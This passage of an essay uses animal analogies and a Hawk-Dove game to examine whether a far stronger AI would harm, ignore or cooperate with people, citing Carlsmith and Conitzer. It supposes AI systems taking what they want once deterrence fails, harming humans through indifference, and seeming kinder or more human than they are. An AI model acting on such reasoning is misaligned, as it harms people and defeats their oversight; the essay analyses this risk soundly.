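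This arrangement also depends on the monkeys' ability to defend themselves. Researchers saw a wolf grab a young gelada, and other monkeys attacked the wolf, made it drop the infant and drove it away. A wolf that eats young geladas risks being attacked and having less success hunting later. A herd of geladas is close enough to wolves in strength for this threat to deter them.

A more powerful species has less reason to harm a weaker one that it can easily avoid. People mostly avoid jellyfish, because swimming somewhere else is easier than exterminating them. But when jellyfish began to damage fisheries in South Korea, engineers there built robots to shred them. Humans live on most of the best land and use most of the electricity, so an AI system whose goals required either might find us hard to avoid.

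Indifference is even more common. Most people never think about plankton, and plankton survive, but carbon dioxide from human activity has made the surface of the sea about 30% more acidic, which makes it harder for some plankton to build their shells. People did most of their damage to other species while pursuing other goals, so a more powerful party that pays no attention to us might still harm us. Any list of the species that live alongside people today also leaves out those that died out, such as the ground sloths.

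Optimists also argue that greater power makes it easier to avoid others or cooperate with them, as well as to destroy them, so more power would not by itself make destruction more likely. This argument leaves out the weaker side's declining ability to strike back as the gap in power grows.

### A fight between unequal sides

The Hawk-Dove game helps explain why rival animals often avoid fighting, but its result changes when one of them is much stronger. Suppose two sides want the same thing. If both fight, the winner gains V = 2 and the other side loses C = 4. If only one is willing to fight, that side takes all of it, and if neither is, they share it.

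When the sides are equally strong, each has a half chance of winning, so a fight brings each an average of half of 2 − 4, or −1:

| Your choice | The other side fights | The other side gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | −1 | 2 |
| Give way | 0 | 1 |

Neither choice is always best. With these numbers, a large population of equals settles at half hawks, and three-quarters of meetings end without a fight.

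Now suppose that one side is stronger and wins a fight with probability p. Its average gain from fighting is:

pV − (1 − p)C = 2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4

Against a side that fights, fighting back is better than giving way, which brings zero, when p is greater than C/(V + C), or 2/3. Against a side that gives way, fighting is better anyway, because it brings 2 instead of 1. A side that wins more than two-thirds of the time should therefore fight whatever the other side does.

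| Stronger side's chance of winning | Its average payoff from a fight | Weaker side's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | −1 |
| 60% | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| 67% | 0 | −2 |
| 75% | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| 90% | 1.4 | −3.4 |

Once the stronger side is certain to fight, the weaker side does best to give way and get nothing. There may be no violence, but only because the stronger side takes everything it wants. So if deterrence keeps the peace, it does so only while the two sides are roughly equal, and it fails if one keeps growing stronger.

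A weaker side can raise this threshold by making defeat worse for the stronger side. If the loss from defeat were 18 instead of 4, the stronger side would need to win 90% of the time before fighting was always its best choice. A weaker side can also harm the stronger side even when it loses, which this version of the game leaves out. A wasp would lose almost any fight with a person, but the person might still give up a slice of cake to avoid being stung.

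The game also leaves out trade. Suppose sharing lets the stronger side trade with the weaker one, and the stronger side values this trade at T. Sharing then brings it 1 + T, while taking everything brings 2, so if the weaker side is willing to share, the stronger side does better by sharing when T is more than 1. Grace argued in a 2023 essay that people don't trade with ants largely because the two can't communicate, though ants could do useful work in places too small for us. AI systems and people can already talk to each other, which makes trade easier. But T can fall if the stronger side finds a cheaper supplier, as happened when engines replaced horses.

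Repeated encounters can also keep the peace, since each side can punish an attack the next time they meet. This doesn't protect a side that is too weak to punish the other, or one that is wiped out in the first fight.

Finally, neither side in the game cares about the other. If the stronger side cared even a little, the result could be very different, because the weaker side might need very little. A party with a thousand times the resources people need could leave them enough by giving up only 0.1% of its resources. Mountain gorillas benefit from roughly this kind of concern, since protecting them costs humanity a tiny part of its wealth. But slight concern may not be enough when harming a species is profitable, as it is with chickens.

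### Gentleness towards other species

Carlsmith thinks talk of AI as a second species leaves out a great deal, because people mostly describe AI as a tool or a competitor. He would like to add "fellow-creature". In one of his examples, the documentary *My Octopus Teacher*, the filmmaker Craig Foster visits the same wild octopus day after day until she reaches out to touch his hand and later rests on his chest. Foster is curious and very careful with her, and he can safely be so because an octopus poses little danger to him.

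Timothy Treadwell was affectionate towards animals stronger than he was. He spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Werner Herzog, who made the film *Grizzly Man* about him, saw only "the overwhelming indifference of nature" in the bears' faces, and no kinship or mercy. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, though they didn't return the feeling.

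Gentleness protects the weaker side when the stronger side is the gentle one, and Treadwell's kindness did not change the bears. Unlike bears, AI systems are likely to understand people extremely well. Carlsmith warns that they may also have reasons to seem more human than they are. They could understand people without being kind, as a good fraudster does. But humans have some influence over whether AI systems are kind, and Treadwell had no such influence over the bears.

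### Humans who work for ants

Even a stronger party that wanted to help might find it hard to know how. The computer scientist Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines that ants had somehow made humans serve them. He asks what the ants could have told these humans to do, using only ideas that ants have, and tries seven arrangements:

| What the humans may do | What happens |
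|---|---|
| Help with tasks that ants understand | They build bridges and spear anteaters, but never study disease, which destroys colonies |
| Whatever satisfies their desire to protect ants | They farm anteaters so that they can have the satisfaction of killing them, and some ants get eaten |
| Study freely, but help only in the old ways | They identify the fungus that is killing the ants and don't treat it |
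| Inform the ants, but not act | They can tell them about food and predators but can't explain infection |
| Take only actions that ants would recognise | They steer infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug |
| Anything that leaves ant hills as they are | They fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect ants, which never leave Earth |
| Whatever they think ants would want if ants understood more | After much controversy, a council decides to send some ants travelling at nearly the speed of light |

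Conitzer finds none of these fully satisfactory. If the humans may do only what ants understand, they can't provide the help that ants need most. If they may do more, the ants no longer decide what happens to them, even though everyone involved wants to serve the ants. He thinks the difficulty may depend on whether there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligent AI might work them out and act well without much guidance. But he points out that people might not like the answer, for example if the right thing to do were to fill the universe with lizards and let humanity gradually die out.

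The comparison with ants may exaggerate the problem. Conitzer accepts that AI might end up only somewhat more intelligent than the best human experts. People could then still follow its reasoning, given enough time and help. They can also give instructions that no ant could, such as "explain your plan before you start" and "stop if we change our minds". A patient can make a sensible decision about an operation without knowing how the anaesthetic works, because she knows what pain is and whether she wants to walk again, though she still has to trust the surgeon about the rest. Some of Conitzer's arrangements reduce the need for trust by forbidding AI systems to do anything they can't explain, but people might then have to go without the equivalent of the antifungal drug.
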